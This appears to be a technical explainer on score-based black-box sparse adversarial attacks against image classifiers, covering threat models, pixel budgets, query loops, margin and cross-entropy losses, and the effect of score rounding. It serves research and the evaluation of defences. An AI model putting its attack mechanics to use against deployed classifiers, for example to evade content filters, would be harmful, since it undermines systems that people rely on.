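# Score-based black-box sparse attacks on image classifiers: what the attacker is allowed to know

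## Background: classifiers, confidence scores and attacks that change few pixels

An image classifier takes a picture and guesses what it shows, usually with a confidence score for each possible answer. A score-based black-box sparse attack aims to make the classifier guess wrong. The attacker changes a few pixels, submits the altered picture and uses the returned scores to choose the next change. "Black-box" means that the attacker cannot look inside the classifier, and "sparse" means that only a few pixels change.

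Researchers fooled spam filters before they fooled image classifiers. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attacks on simple spam filters appeared in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks, the models now used for most image classification.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. Papers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. The classifier is a function f that maps all of them to K numbers, one for each class. In a neural network, the weights learned in training determine this function.

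The last layer of the network gives each class i a raw value zᵢ, called its logit. Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest pᵢ.

Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with three classes. Given a photograph of a cat, a classifier produces logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, which add up to about 188.7. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.13 for cat, 0.87 for car and 0.00 for frog. The classifier therefore predicts "car", which is wrong even though no attacker has changed the image.

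Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so the label is the same whether one reads logits or probabilities. It discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. The differences between logits can still be recovered from the probabilities. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.87/0.13 is about 1.9, which is 5.1 minus 3.2. Someone who receives the probabilities at full precision therefore knows how far the leading class is ahead of each of the others, and an attacker needs little more than that. Rounding removes this information for unlikely classes. Frog's probability is about 0.001, which becomes 0.00 at two decimals.

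The confidence scores that a classifier returns are usually these probabilities, though some attacks assume that it returns the logits instead. NIST's definition of a score-based attack covers both.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier err, but still close enough to the original that a person would classify it correctly. If x is the original image, y its correct class and δ the change, an untargeted attack succeeds when the highest-scoring class of x + δ is not y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the highest-scoring class is t, a class the attacker chose beforehand. For both kinds of attack, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) also requires that x + δ be a valid image and that δ belong to a set of permitted changes. Much of the disagreement between papers is about that set.

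Some researchers count an attack as successful even if it doesn't produce a wrong label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) includes lowering the classifier's confidence in the right answer among an attacker's possible goals.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported each result for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. A targeted success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these it describes. An untargeted attack can settle for the easiest class, since any wrong class counts as success. Images that the classifier already gets wrong need no attack, so Croce and colleagues compute their success rates only over images that it first classified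 correctly.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. An attacker could make a dense change by moving every pixel one step, to 57, 230, 25 and 3, or a sparse change by turning only the 24 into 255. Three common measures of size do not all rank these two changes in the same order.

| Measure | What it records | Dense change | Sparse change |
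|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | largest change to any one value | 1 | 231 |
| l2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 2 | 231 |
| l0 | number of pixels that differ | 4 | 1 |

Most early work limited l∞ or l2, which leads to changes across many pixels that are too faint to see. Carlini and Wagner fooled one ImageNet network by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a single step on the 0-to-255 scale. A limit on l0 restricts the attacker to very few pixels but allows any change to them, which usually produces a scatter of garish dots.

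Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show an image in which only 0.04% of the pixels have changed, yet the changes are easy to see. They regard this as a weakness and propose confining the changes to busy regions of the image and to shifts in brightness. But they think large localised changes are more realistic than dense attacks, which must adjust every pixel, because localised changes resemble a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen. Croce and colleagues are less concerned about visibility, since the changed pixels can be seen but leave the content of the picture intact. How much visibility matters surely depends on whether a person looks at the image before the classifier's answer takes effect.

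Requiring the result to be a valid image barely affects dense attacks but severely limits sparse ones. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) demonstrated this with a simple sparse variant of an existing attack. On an ImageNet network, the variant fooled the classifier almost every time while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but it relied on impossible colours, such as a red value above 255. When the researchers clipped every value to the valid range, the share of fooled images fell to 13%.

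### Counting pixels, counting channels

For colour images "number of pixels" needs a convention, because each pixel has three channels. Croce and Hein count a pixel once if any of its channels has changed:

l0(x′ − x) = Σᵢ maxⱼ 1[x′ᵢⱼ ≠ xᵢⱼ]

Here i runs over the pixels, j runs over red, green and blue, and the bracket equals 1 when the two values differ and 0 otherwise. Changing a pixel from (200, 30, 30) to either (200, 30, 255) or (0, 255, 255) counts as one unit.

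The other convention counts each changed channel separately, so the same two changes count as one and three. Carlini and Wagner counted pixels and said that a limit on separate channels did not seem to them a meaningful threat model, though they tested both to compare fairly with older work. Croce and colleagues treat the two as different threat models whose results are not directly comparable, and their own figures support this. With a budget of 50 pixels, their attack left two standard ImageNet networks wrong on 98.2% and 95.8% of test images. With a budget of 50 channel values, which is enough to recolour only 16 pixels completely, the figures were 92.8% and 88.8%.

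*RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) still counts altered channel values rather than pixels. It notes that if all three channels of every affected pixel change, the channel count is three times the pixel count, and both are the same percentage of the image. This conversion doesn't hold when only some of a pixel's channels change. In one of the paper's tests, the median attack ended with 23 altered values, which could lie in as few as 8 pixels or as many as 23.

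Under the current pixel-based definition, as given in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the attacker may change at most k pixels, each to any valid pixel value. The number k is the pixel budget. The pixels need not be neighbours.

Other sparse attacks impose a shape on the changed pixels. A patch gathers them into one block, and a frame puts them in a border around the picture. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, Croce and colleagues test patches of 20 by 20 pixels (400 in total) and frames two pixels wide (1,776 in total). Both are far larger than the 50 scattered pixels that sufficed above. An attacker who must keep to a shape has fewer arrangements to choose from and needs to change more pixels. However, a patch can be printed as a physical object. *STROKE* (2026), which also works with structured occlusions, makes the same distinction between structured attacks and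 unrestricted l0 attacks, where any pixels may change.

### The two standard datasets

Nearly all the experiments use one of two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 images are tiny, while ImageNet contains ordinary photographs that researchers usually resize before classification.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, at the usual size |
|---|---|---|
| Width and height | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
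| Pixels | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Channel values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |

A pixel budget is hard to interpret without the image size. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests a defence against attacks that change 10 or 30 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 1% or 2.9% of its pixels. On ImageNet, the attacks can change 100 or 300 pixels, but this is only 0.2% or 0.6% of the image.

Even the smallest of these budgets, 10 pixels out of 1,024, allows about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose the pixels, before any decision about colour. Finding the smallest set of pixels that changes the label is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as images grow. Practical attacks therefore look for a set that is small enough.

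### Four kinds of access

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients, which measure how sensitive each score is to a small change in each pixel value. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, which many white-box attacks do not use.

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example without contacting the target. The attacker builds it on a surrogate model, their own classifier for a similar task, and hopes that it also fools the target. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, class this as a black-box attack and note that a survey of the field puts it in a separate category.

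In a score-based attack, the attacker sends images to the target and reads the confidence scores that it returns for each one.

A label-only attacker also sends images but sees only the predicted class. Papers also call this setting decision-based or hard-label. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a car a score of 0.87 for "car", and changing one pixel lowers it to 0.80. A score-based attacker learns that the change helped, while a label-only attacker sees "car" both times and learns almost nothing. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues decline to compare the query counts of their label-only attack with those of score-based methods.

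### Early sparse attacks followed gradients

The best-known early sparse attack is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2015. It first computes the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class output with respect to every input value. It uses this table to build a "saliency map", which ranks inputs by how strongly they would raise the target class's output while lowering the others. It then alters the top-ranked inputs, recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen wrong digit 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input values on average, or about 32 pixels of a 784-pixel image. The attacker needed the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data.

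JSMA scales badly to large images because the usual version scores inputs in pairs, and an ImageNet picture has about 11 billion pairs of channel values. Modas and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet tests because it required too much computation.

Their own attack, SparseFool, uses geometry instead of searching over pairs. Near a given image, the boundary between "car" and "not car" is almost flat, so a plane can approximate it. SparseFool first runs a dense attack to find a nearby point just across the boundary, and uses the gradients there to orient the plane. It then changes one input value at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to crossing the boundary, and stops each at the edge of the legal range. If the boundary curves away from the plane, SparseFool fits a new plane and repeats the process. On CIFAR-10, its changes were 2.4 times sparser than JSMA's, and it ran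 15.5 times faster.

A few early sparse attacks did not use gradients. One of them, the one-pixel attack, used an evolutionary search instead. The main line of white-box attacks kept refining the use of gradients. Croce and Hein's PGD₀ takes a gradient step on the whole image and then keeps only the k pixels where the step matters most. According to *SegPAR* (2026), PGD₀ tends to get stuck at poor solutions, and a later method, sparse PGD, tries to reduce this problem by choosing separately which pixels to change and what colour to give them. Sparse PGD uses gradients for both choices.

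## What the score-only attacker can see, and what is withheld

A score-only attacker has no gradients and must work out from the classifier's scores which pixels to change and what colours to give them. How hard that is depends on what else the attacker has, which varies among papers that all use the word "black-box". A threat model specifies this. Croce and colleagues use the term for the combination of the attacker's goal, the attacker's level of knowledge and the set of permitted changes. An attack that uses something outside the threat model may still be a good attack, but its success rate was measured under different conditions.

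### The terms

A score-based sparse attack on one image begins with these grants and limits:

- one image x, which the classifier labels correctly, and its correct label y
- the size of image that the classifier takes (h × w pixels with three channels) and the range of valid values, here 0 to 1
- the score vector f(z) = (f₁(z), …, f_K(z)) for every valid image z that the attacker submits
- a query budget N
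- a pixel budget k

The untargeted task is to find, within N queries, an image x′ that satisfies

arg maxᵣ fᵣ(x′) ≠ y,  l0(x′ − x) ≤ k,  x′ ∈ [0, 1]^(h×w×3)

A targeted attack replaces the first condition with arg maxᵣ fᵣ(x′) = t. If the queries run out before the attacker finds such an image, the attack fails. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) gives nearly the same definition for score-based attacks in general, with a perturbation budget in place of the pixel count. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes explicit that the queries are adaptive, so each submitted image can depend on all the earlier answers.

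The attacker does not get the weights, architecture, gradients or training data, and may not use surrogate models or auxiliary images (any image other than x). The attacker may still estimate a gradient by submitting two nearly identical images and comparing their scores, but each comparison uses up queries. Croce and colleagues gave two white-box attacks gradients estimated this way so that the attacks could compete under score-only terms.

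Knowing the correct label saves the attacker at most one query on a correctly classified image, because the classifier's first answer is that label. *STROKE* defines its attack using the prediction on the clean image in place of the correct label y. The two definitions differ only on images that the classifier already gets wrong. If it classifies a cat as a car, an attack that changes the answer to "cat" counts as a success under *STROKE*'s definition.

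The valid range for pixel values matters much more. The first attack in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) picks one pixel at random and sets its channels to plus or minus a fixed number p. With p = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images were each enough to change the label. The paper warns that some of its values of p leave the valid range, and 100 is almost certainly one of them, so no ordinary picture file could contain such a pixel. The paper's second attack, a local search, always ends with a valid image, but it tests candidate pixels with an unrestricted p along the way. An attacker who can only upload ordinary pictures could not submit all of those test images.

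A pixel budget should also hold for each image separately. *STROKE*, which paints thin rectangles over the image, stops adding them once average coverage across a batch reaches a threshold, so a single image can exceed the nominal 1% or 2%.

### What other images would buy

An attacker's reason for wanting auxiliary images is clearest in label-only attacks. The attack by Zhou and colleagues has to start from an image that already fools the classifier. It uses one query to confirm this, then restores the original pixel values group by group, keeping each restoration that leaves the label wrong. It works in this direction because an attacker who started from the original image could not measure progress until the label changed. In a targeted attack, the classifier must already assign the starting image to the target class, and the obvious source is a photograph of that class. Vo, Abbasnejad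 and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, knew of no method for generating a random coloured image that a classifier would assign to a chosen class. A score-based attacker can start from x, since the target class's score can rise long before the label changes.

Patch attacks have used prepared material of a different kind. Croce and colleagues compare their patches with those of TPA, a rival method that draws on a predefined dictionary of patches. The dictionary turned out to be dispensable. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, their own method fooled two ImageNet networks on 87.8% and 79.5% of images without one, against 46.1% and 49.0% for TPA. (TPA sometimes stops early to save queries, so it may not have used its full allowance.)

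Croce and colleagues use auxiliary images for one task, making universal patches, which are meant to push any picture towards a chosen class. They score each candidate patch on a batch of 30 training images. This attack falls outside the terms above, and probably has to, because a patch tuned on a single image can't be expected to work on others.

An attacker with more data can train a surrogate classifier and compute its gradients locally. According to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), attackers who combine a surrogate with queries use it to find a better starting point or better search directions, and some retrain the surrogate on the target's outputs. An attacker can also train a generator, a network that produces promising perturbations. One such generator improved Square Attack, a leading score-based attack for dense changes, even though the generator's training images only partly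 resembled the target's. Pure transfer attacks rely on the surrogate alone, which *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents as a way to avoid repeated queries.

Suya and colleagues report that transfer attacks lose much of their success when the surrogate's data no longer resembles the target's. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) requires much less similarity. Its attacker queries the target but also has as few as 1,000 images, whose content and labels may differ substantially from the target's, and some pretrained models with other architectures and training data. Anyone could collect such images from public datasets or social media. Withholding auxiliary images therefore serves to isolate how much an attacker can learn from the scores alone, not to predict what attackers will have.

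### Random colours in place of photographs

A sparse attack still needs colours to put into the pixels it changes. Vo and colleagues get them from a synthetic image x̂, which they generate once for each attack. It has the same size as x, and each channel of each pixel is set at random to 0 or 1. Every pixel is therefore black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. A binary mask u marks the pixels to replace:

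x′ = u · x̂ + (1 − u) · x

Each pixel takes its colour from the synthetic image where the mask u is 1 and keeps its original colour where u is 0. The pixel values of x′ are therefore always valid, and x′ stays within the pixel budget if the mask has at most k ones. The attacker now has to search only for the mask.

Vo and colleagues describe the search space as eight times smaller than one in which each pixel may take any of the eight colours. That factor applies to each pixel, so for ten pixels chosen together, fixing the colours reduces the number of possible colourings from 8¹⁰, about a billion, to one.

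Assigning each pixel one fixed random colour could give a well-placed pixel the wrong colour. Vo and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, using 500 queries and 10 changed pixels. With so few queries, allowing a choice of colours lowered the success rate from 68.2% with one fixed random colour per pixel to 60.1% with a choice of two and 57.9% with a choice of four.

In the same test, replacing the synthetic image of random colours with a photograph from the target class, the kind of starting image that label-only attacks use, reduced success to 62.7%. With 40 pixels the gap was much smaller, at 97.2% against 98.5%. The photograph probably did worse because photographs contain fewer extreme values. Drawing each channel evenly between 0 and 1 gave 55.5% at 10 pixels, and drawing it from a bell curve around mid-grey gave 41.5%. The photograph did better than both of these,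 so its content may have helped a little.

The attacker doesn't need a lucky random seed either. When Vo and colleagues repeated the 10-pixel attacks with ten different seeds, the success rate stayed between 68.1% and 68.7%. The pixel attack by Croce and colleagues also works without photographs. It stores no synthetic image and gives each newly chosen pixel one of the same eight colours at random.

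### Where the setting sits among black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knows, whereas earlier surveys sorted them by method. Their taxonomy has four axes.

| Axis | Categories, from least to most help for the attacker | Score-only sparse attack |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive access | no queries before the final image; queries with feedback | queries with feedback |
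| Feedback | label only; scores of the top k classes; complete score vector | complete score vector |
| Quality of auxiliary data | no overlap with the target's data; partial overlap; complete overlap | none held, so filed under "no overlap" |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | too little to train a useful model; enough to train one | none held, so filed under "too little" |

(The k in "top k classes" is a number of classes and has nothing to do with the pixel budget.)

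The attacker's data overlaps with the target's training set if they contain some of the same kinds of data, even if they share no files. For example, an attacker's own photographs of dogs overlap with other people's photographs of dogs used to train the classifier, even if the two sets are labeled differently. Overlap is complete when the attacker's data comes from the same distribution as the training set and has the same classes.

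Pretrained models complicate this scheme, and Suya and colleagues treat them as a sub-axis. Someone who downloads an ImageNet classifier may have no images, yet the model carries information about the images it was trained on. They therefore record such an attacker as having no initial data, but rate the data quality according to the downloaded model's training data. Using one ImageNet classifier to attack another counts as complete overlap.

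Crossing the axes gives a table with 24 cells, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. The score-only setting lies in one of the cells with the most published attacks, where the row for no overlap and too little data meets the column for the complete score vector. They call using no auxiliary data the strictest case within that column, but the column itself gives the attacker more information per query than the other three. A success rate from this cell therefore applies only to attackers who have no auxiliary data and receive the complete score vector from each query.

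The cell also includes some attackers who have slightly more than the contract allows. An attacker with a handful of unrelated images would still fall in it, and so might the attacker in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, who has 1,000 images and some unrelated pretrained models. The four axes do not record the query budget or the kind of change allowed, so sparse and dense attacks share cells.

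*SoK* (2026), a later survey that shares the first one's short title but covers colluding attackers, also separates top-k scores from full ones. By default, its attacker knows which defences are in place, a kind of knowledge the four axes don't include. The papers on sparse attacks mostly don't specify whether the attacker knows this.

### What individual papers assume

Most of these attacks use much less than the complete score vector. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, assume access to the class probabilities and call the attack "semi-black-box", but their search uses only one probability. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search needs the true class's probability and, to check for success, the ranking of the classes. They state that it does not need the complete vector. They also consider a stricter goal than usual, which is to push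 the correct label out of the classifier's top few guesses.

| Attack | What it reads from each answer | Limit on effort | Other images, or departures from the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | predicted label | 5,000 trials per ImageNet image | no other images; pixel values may be invalid |
| Local search, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan | true class's probability and the ranking | a cap on rounds | no other images; test images may be invalid |
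| One-pixel attack, Su and colleagues | probability of the target class or the true class; top rival to check success | 100 generations of 400 candidates | none |
| Sparse-RS, Croce and colleagues | scores for a margin loss (untargeted) or cross-entropy loss (targeted) | 10,000 queries for untargeted pixel attacks on ImageNet | none, except training images for universal patches |
| BruSLeAttack, Vo and colleagues | probabilities, for the same two losses | 500 queries on CIFAR-10, up to 10,000 on ImageNet | one random synthetic image |
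| *STROKE* | probability of the originally predicted class or the target class | 5,000 or 10,000 rounds | no other images; area limit applies to a batch average |

The margin loss used by Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack needs only two scores, those of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, these are the two highest scores. A service that returned only the top two classes and their scores would therefore give the attacker everything this loss needs.

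The assumption that the attacker sees the complete score vector matters mainly for targeted attacks. If the classifier returns probabilities, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the target class's probability, but at the start of the attack that class may rank 600th out of 1,000, and a short list of top scores would omit it. If the classifier returns logits, the attacker needs all of them, because the loss compares the target's logit with the whole set.

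The limits on the attacker's effort are hard to compare. Su and colleagues cap the number of generations: their search starts with 400 candidates and runs for up to 100 generations of 400, for a maximum of 40,400 evaluations. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, they ran this search once for each of the nine wrong classes and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any run succeeded, so a single image could take more than 360,000 evaluations. The local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan begins by testing a random 10% of the pixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, this takes about 5,000 queries, half of the total that Croce and colleagues allow.

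### Assumptions hidden in the notation

These papers all treat the classifier as a mathematical function f. It always returns the same output for the same input, gives one exact score for each class, acts on precisely the input it receives, and keeps no record of earlier inputs. Each of these assumptions supports a particular part of the attack, but a classifier on someone else's server may violate all of them. Later sections examine whether real services satisfy them.

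Repeatable answers matter because the attacker compares each new loss with the best one so far. Sparse-RS stores that best value and never measures it again. Suppose the stored margin is 0.30 and the server adds a little random noise. A change that raises the true margin to 0.32 might be measured as 0.25, and the attack would accept it. It would then reject a real improvement to 0.27, because 0.27 is higher than the stored 0.25. Defences such as *Random Logit Scaling* alter the scores on purpose. Scores can also change unintentionally, when the server's model is replaced halfway through an attack. Suya and colleagues exclude targets that change over time from their taxonomy.

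Unrounded scores matter most when the class the attacker cares about is unlikely, since rounding hides small probabilities. If scores were rounded to two decimals, a change that raised the target class's probability from 0.001 to 0.003 would look useless to the attacker.

Vo and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service that does not return a score for every class. It returned a varying number of scores, which were neither probabilities nor logits. They switched to using the gap between the top label's score and the target label's score, which an attacker can calculate only while the service returns a score for the target.

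Exact control of the pixels means that nothing alters the image between the attacker and the model. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan treat preprocessing as an external step and assume that every image has already been through it. But a service may shrink a picture before classifying it. If it reduces a picture 1,000 pixels wide to 224, each pixel the model receives combines about 20 uploaded ones, and recolouring one of those may barely change it. The terms therefore include the model's input size, so that the attacker can upload a picture that needs no shrinking. Compression can also spread a changed pixel's colour into its neighbours. Storing the values as whole numbers does not change the eight extreme colours, because their channel values of 0 and 1 become exactly 0 and 255.

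Finally, the attack assumes that the server does not link queries to one another. Every image that Sparse-RS submits differs from the original in at most k pixels, so any two queries differ in at most 2k. With k = 50 on an ImageNet image, that is 100 of 50,176 pixels. An attack that uses its full budget would send the server 10,000 images, any two of which share at least 99.8% of their pixels.

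## The query loop and the loss computed from returned scores

An attack that makes 10,000 queries about one picture repeats the same cycle up to 10,000 times. The attacker changes some pixels, submits the picture, reduces the returned scores to a single number (the loss), and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen. The attacker chooses how to calculate the loss and can use any formula that can be computed from the returned scores.

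### One round

Croce and colleagues write the cycle out for Sparse-RS. Between rounds the attacker stores a set M of k pixel positions, the colours Δ for those positions, and L*, the lowest loss so far. A round then runs as follows:

1. Alter M and Δ to get M′ and Δ′, where M′ again holds k positions.
2. Take a fresh copy of the original image x and paint the colours Δ′ at the positions M′. The result is the candidate x′.
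3. Submit x′ and read its scores.
4. Compute the loss L(x′).
5. If L(x′) is below L*, store M′, Δ′ and L(x′) in place of the old values. Otherwise discard them.
6. Stop if the classifier got x′ wrong or if the query budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Step 2 enforces the pixel budget. The attack builds each candidate from the original image, so discarded changes don't accumulate. Sparse-RS uses the whole pixel budget from the start, because its designers expect larger changes to fool the classifier sooner. The generic loop in *Dashed Line Defense* starts with no pixels changed.

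Sparse attacks differ mostly in step 1, the rule for proposing candidates. Score-based attacks in general share the remaining steps. Zheng and colleagues describe them all with one pipeline, which initialises, queries, generates a perturbation and checks whether to accept it.

The test in step 5 is strict, so the attacker discards a candidate whose loss equals the best loss. Any reduction is enough for the attacker to keep the candidate, whether the loss falls by 0.2 or by 0.0001.

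### The margin loss

For untargeted attacks, Sparse-RS minimises the margin loss, the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes:

L_margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{r≠y} f_r(x′)

The margin is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong, so the attacker can use it both to guide the search and to detect success. When the margin is zero, two classes tie and the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

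Suppose a classifier has four classes and the picture shows a cat. The attacker submits the starting image and then three candidates, A, B and C.

| Image | Cat (true) | Dog | Fox | Owl | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 | |
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | keep |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | discard |
| C | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 | keep, and stop |

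B is better than the starting image, but the attacker already has A and discards B. C succeeds because the classifier now answers "dog".

The formula varies slightly between papers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* subtracts the second-largest probability from the largest, whichever classes they belong to. For C that gives +0.06. This loss is never negative, so the attacker has to check the predicted label to know when to stop.

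### Cross-entropy for a chosen target

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the score of one particular wrong class t to rise. Sparse-RS then minimises the cross-entropy of that class, which Croce and colleagues write in terms of the logits z:

L_CE = −z_t + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Someone who receives only probabilities can compute the same number. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_t = log [exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)] = z_t − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

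and so L_CE = −log p_t.

Comparing two classes i and j removes the sum altogether:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, so an attacker who receives probabilities can compute any loss built on those differences. *ZOO* (2017), an early score-based attack that makes dense changes, relies on this when it replaces the logits in a white-box loss from Carlini and Wagner with log-probabilities.

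Now suppose the attacker wants the classifier to answer "fox". For the same four images, the table gives the cross-entropy and a targeted version of the margin that Zheng and colleagues use, which is the highest score among the other classes minus the score for "fox".

| Image | Fox's probability | Cross-entropy | Targeted margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.07 | 2.66 | 0.63 | |
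| A | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.45 | keep |
| B | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.50 | discard |
| C | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.32 | keep, and continue |

None of the images succeeds. B has the same cross-entropy as A, so the attacker discards it under the strict test. C is the best so far on both measures, but fox is still only the third most likely class, and dog has replaced cat as the most likely.

### The plain class probability

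Some attacks use neither formula. *STROKE* and *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) minimise the true class's probability in untargeted attacks and maximise the target class's probability in targeted ones.

A targeted attack that only keeps or discards candidates makes the same decisions whether it maximizes the target-class probability p_t or minimizes the cross-entropy −log p_t, because one rises exactly when the other falls. The logarithm matters only if the attack uses the size of the change in loss.

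In an untargeted attack, however, the true class's probability doesn't determine the label. In C, "cat" scores 0.38 and "dog" scores higher. Had the other three classes scored 0.22, 0.20 and 0.20, the label would have been "cat" with the same 0.38. The attack therefore has to check the label of every candidate separately, but *STROKE*'s published algorithm checks only the candidates it keeps. Suppose the best image so far scores (0.36, 0.34, 0.20, 0.10), which the classifier still labels "cat". If C comes next, the cat's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.38, so the algorithm discards C even though it fools the classifier.

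If an attack keeps only candidates that lower the loss, the margin loss never causes it to miss a success, because every successful candidate has a negative margin and no earlier, unsuccessful image does. Cross-entropy can cause a miss if the attack checks only the candidates it keeps. For example, the target class may trail another class with a probability of 0.40 in the current image and lead with 0.35 in the next candidate. The attack would reject that successful candidate because its cross-entropy is higher.

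### Why the attacker need not use the training loss

Cross-entropy is also the usual loss for training a classifier, where it measures how well the weights fit the correct labels. The attacker can change only the pixels, not the weights, and needs a number that tends to fall as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer. Many formulas do this, but they rank candidates differently.

Another candidate, D, has scores (0.45, 0.21, 0.19, 0.15). Its margin is 0.24, slightly lower than A's 0.25, so an attacker who subtracts probabilities prefers D. With log-probabilities the margins are 0.76 for D and 0.61 for A, so an attacker who subtracts those prefers A. The two attackers would continue from different images, and the definition of success doesn't determine which of them will succeed sooner.

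*ZOO* reports that the logarithm is essential because a well-trained classifier often gives one class nearly all the probability. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) uses the same loss for the same reason. For example, if the target class has a probability of 0.000006, raising its logit by 0.1 adds only about 0.0000006 to the probability but lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.1. Methods that measure slopes need this larger signal, but methods that only check whether a single probability went up do not.

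*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes once the target class is well ahead. The paper is about transfer attacks, which try to push an image far past the surrogate's decision boundary so that it will also fool another model. This weakness should matter much less to a score-based attacker, who can stop at the first success.

### What rounding hides

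Suppose a candidate lowers the true class's probability from 0.9996 to 0.9991. This is progress, since the other classes' combined probability has more than doubled, from 0.0004 to 0.0009. But a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times, so the loss stays the same and the strict test discards the candidate. To change the returned score, a single candidate would have to bring the true class below 0.995, which means raising the other classes' combined probability more than twelvefold. An attacker could accept ties instead, but then wouldn't know which steps helped. Taking logarithms doesn't help either, because the other classes' scores have been rounded to 0.00 and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

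Targeted attacks can start much further from success. The hardest example in *ZOO* is a picture of a bagel, which the network recognised with 97.0% confidence. The target class, "grand piano", had a probability of 0.0006%. If scores were rounded to two decimals, that probability would have to grow more than 800-fold before the attacker saw anything other than 0.00.

The computer's own arithmetic also rounds scores. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard softmax code returns exactly 1 for the top class once its lead passes a limit set by the number format. The lead is the top logit minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the others, which equals log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the top class's probability. The limit is about 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit. Probabilities of 0.9996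 and 0.9991 correspond to leads of about 7.8 and 7.0, so bfloat16 rounds both to 1. Raising the largest logit further then doesn't change the output, as *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength* (2018) had already pointed out.

This kind of rounding loses less information than cutting off decimals, because floating-point formats represent small numbers much more finely than numbers near 1. If one rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability, a rise in its score from about 0.0004 to 0.0009 is still visible, and an attacker can recover the margin by subtracting that score from 1 at higher precision. An attacker whose loss uses only the true class's probability sees no change, because both values round to 1. *STROKE* uses that loss, and the models in its experiments ran in mixed precision with bfloat16. If the softmax also ran in bfloat16, the loss would have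 been flat at first on the images classified with the highest confidence.

One experiment suggests that coarse scores hinder attacks less than this arithmetic implies. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, reduced classifiers' outputs from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits and ran two gradient-estimating attacks, ZOO and its successor AutoZOOM. On the CIFAR-10 model, AutoZOOM succeeded 99.89% of the time at every precision, while ZOO's success rate rose from 97% at full precision to 100% at the lower ones. Results on handwritten digits didn't change.

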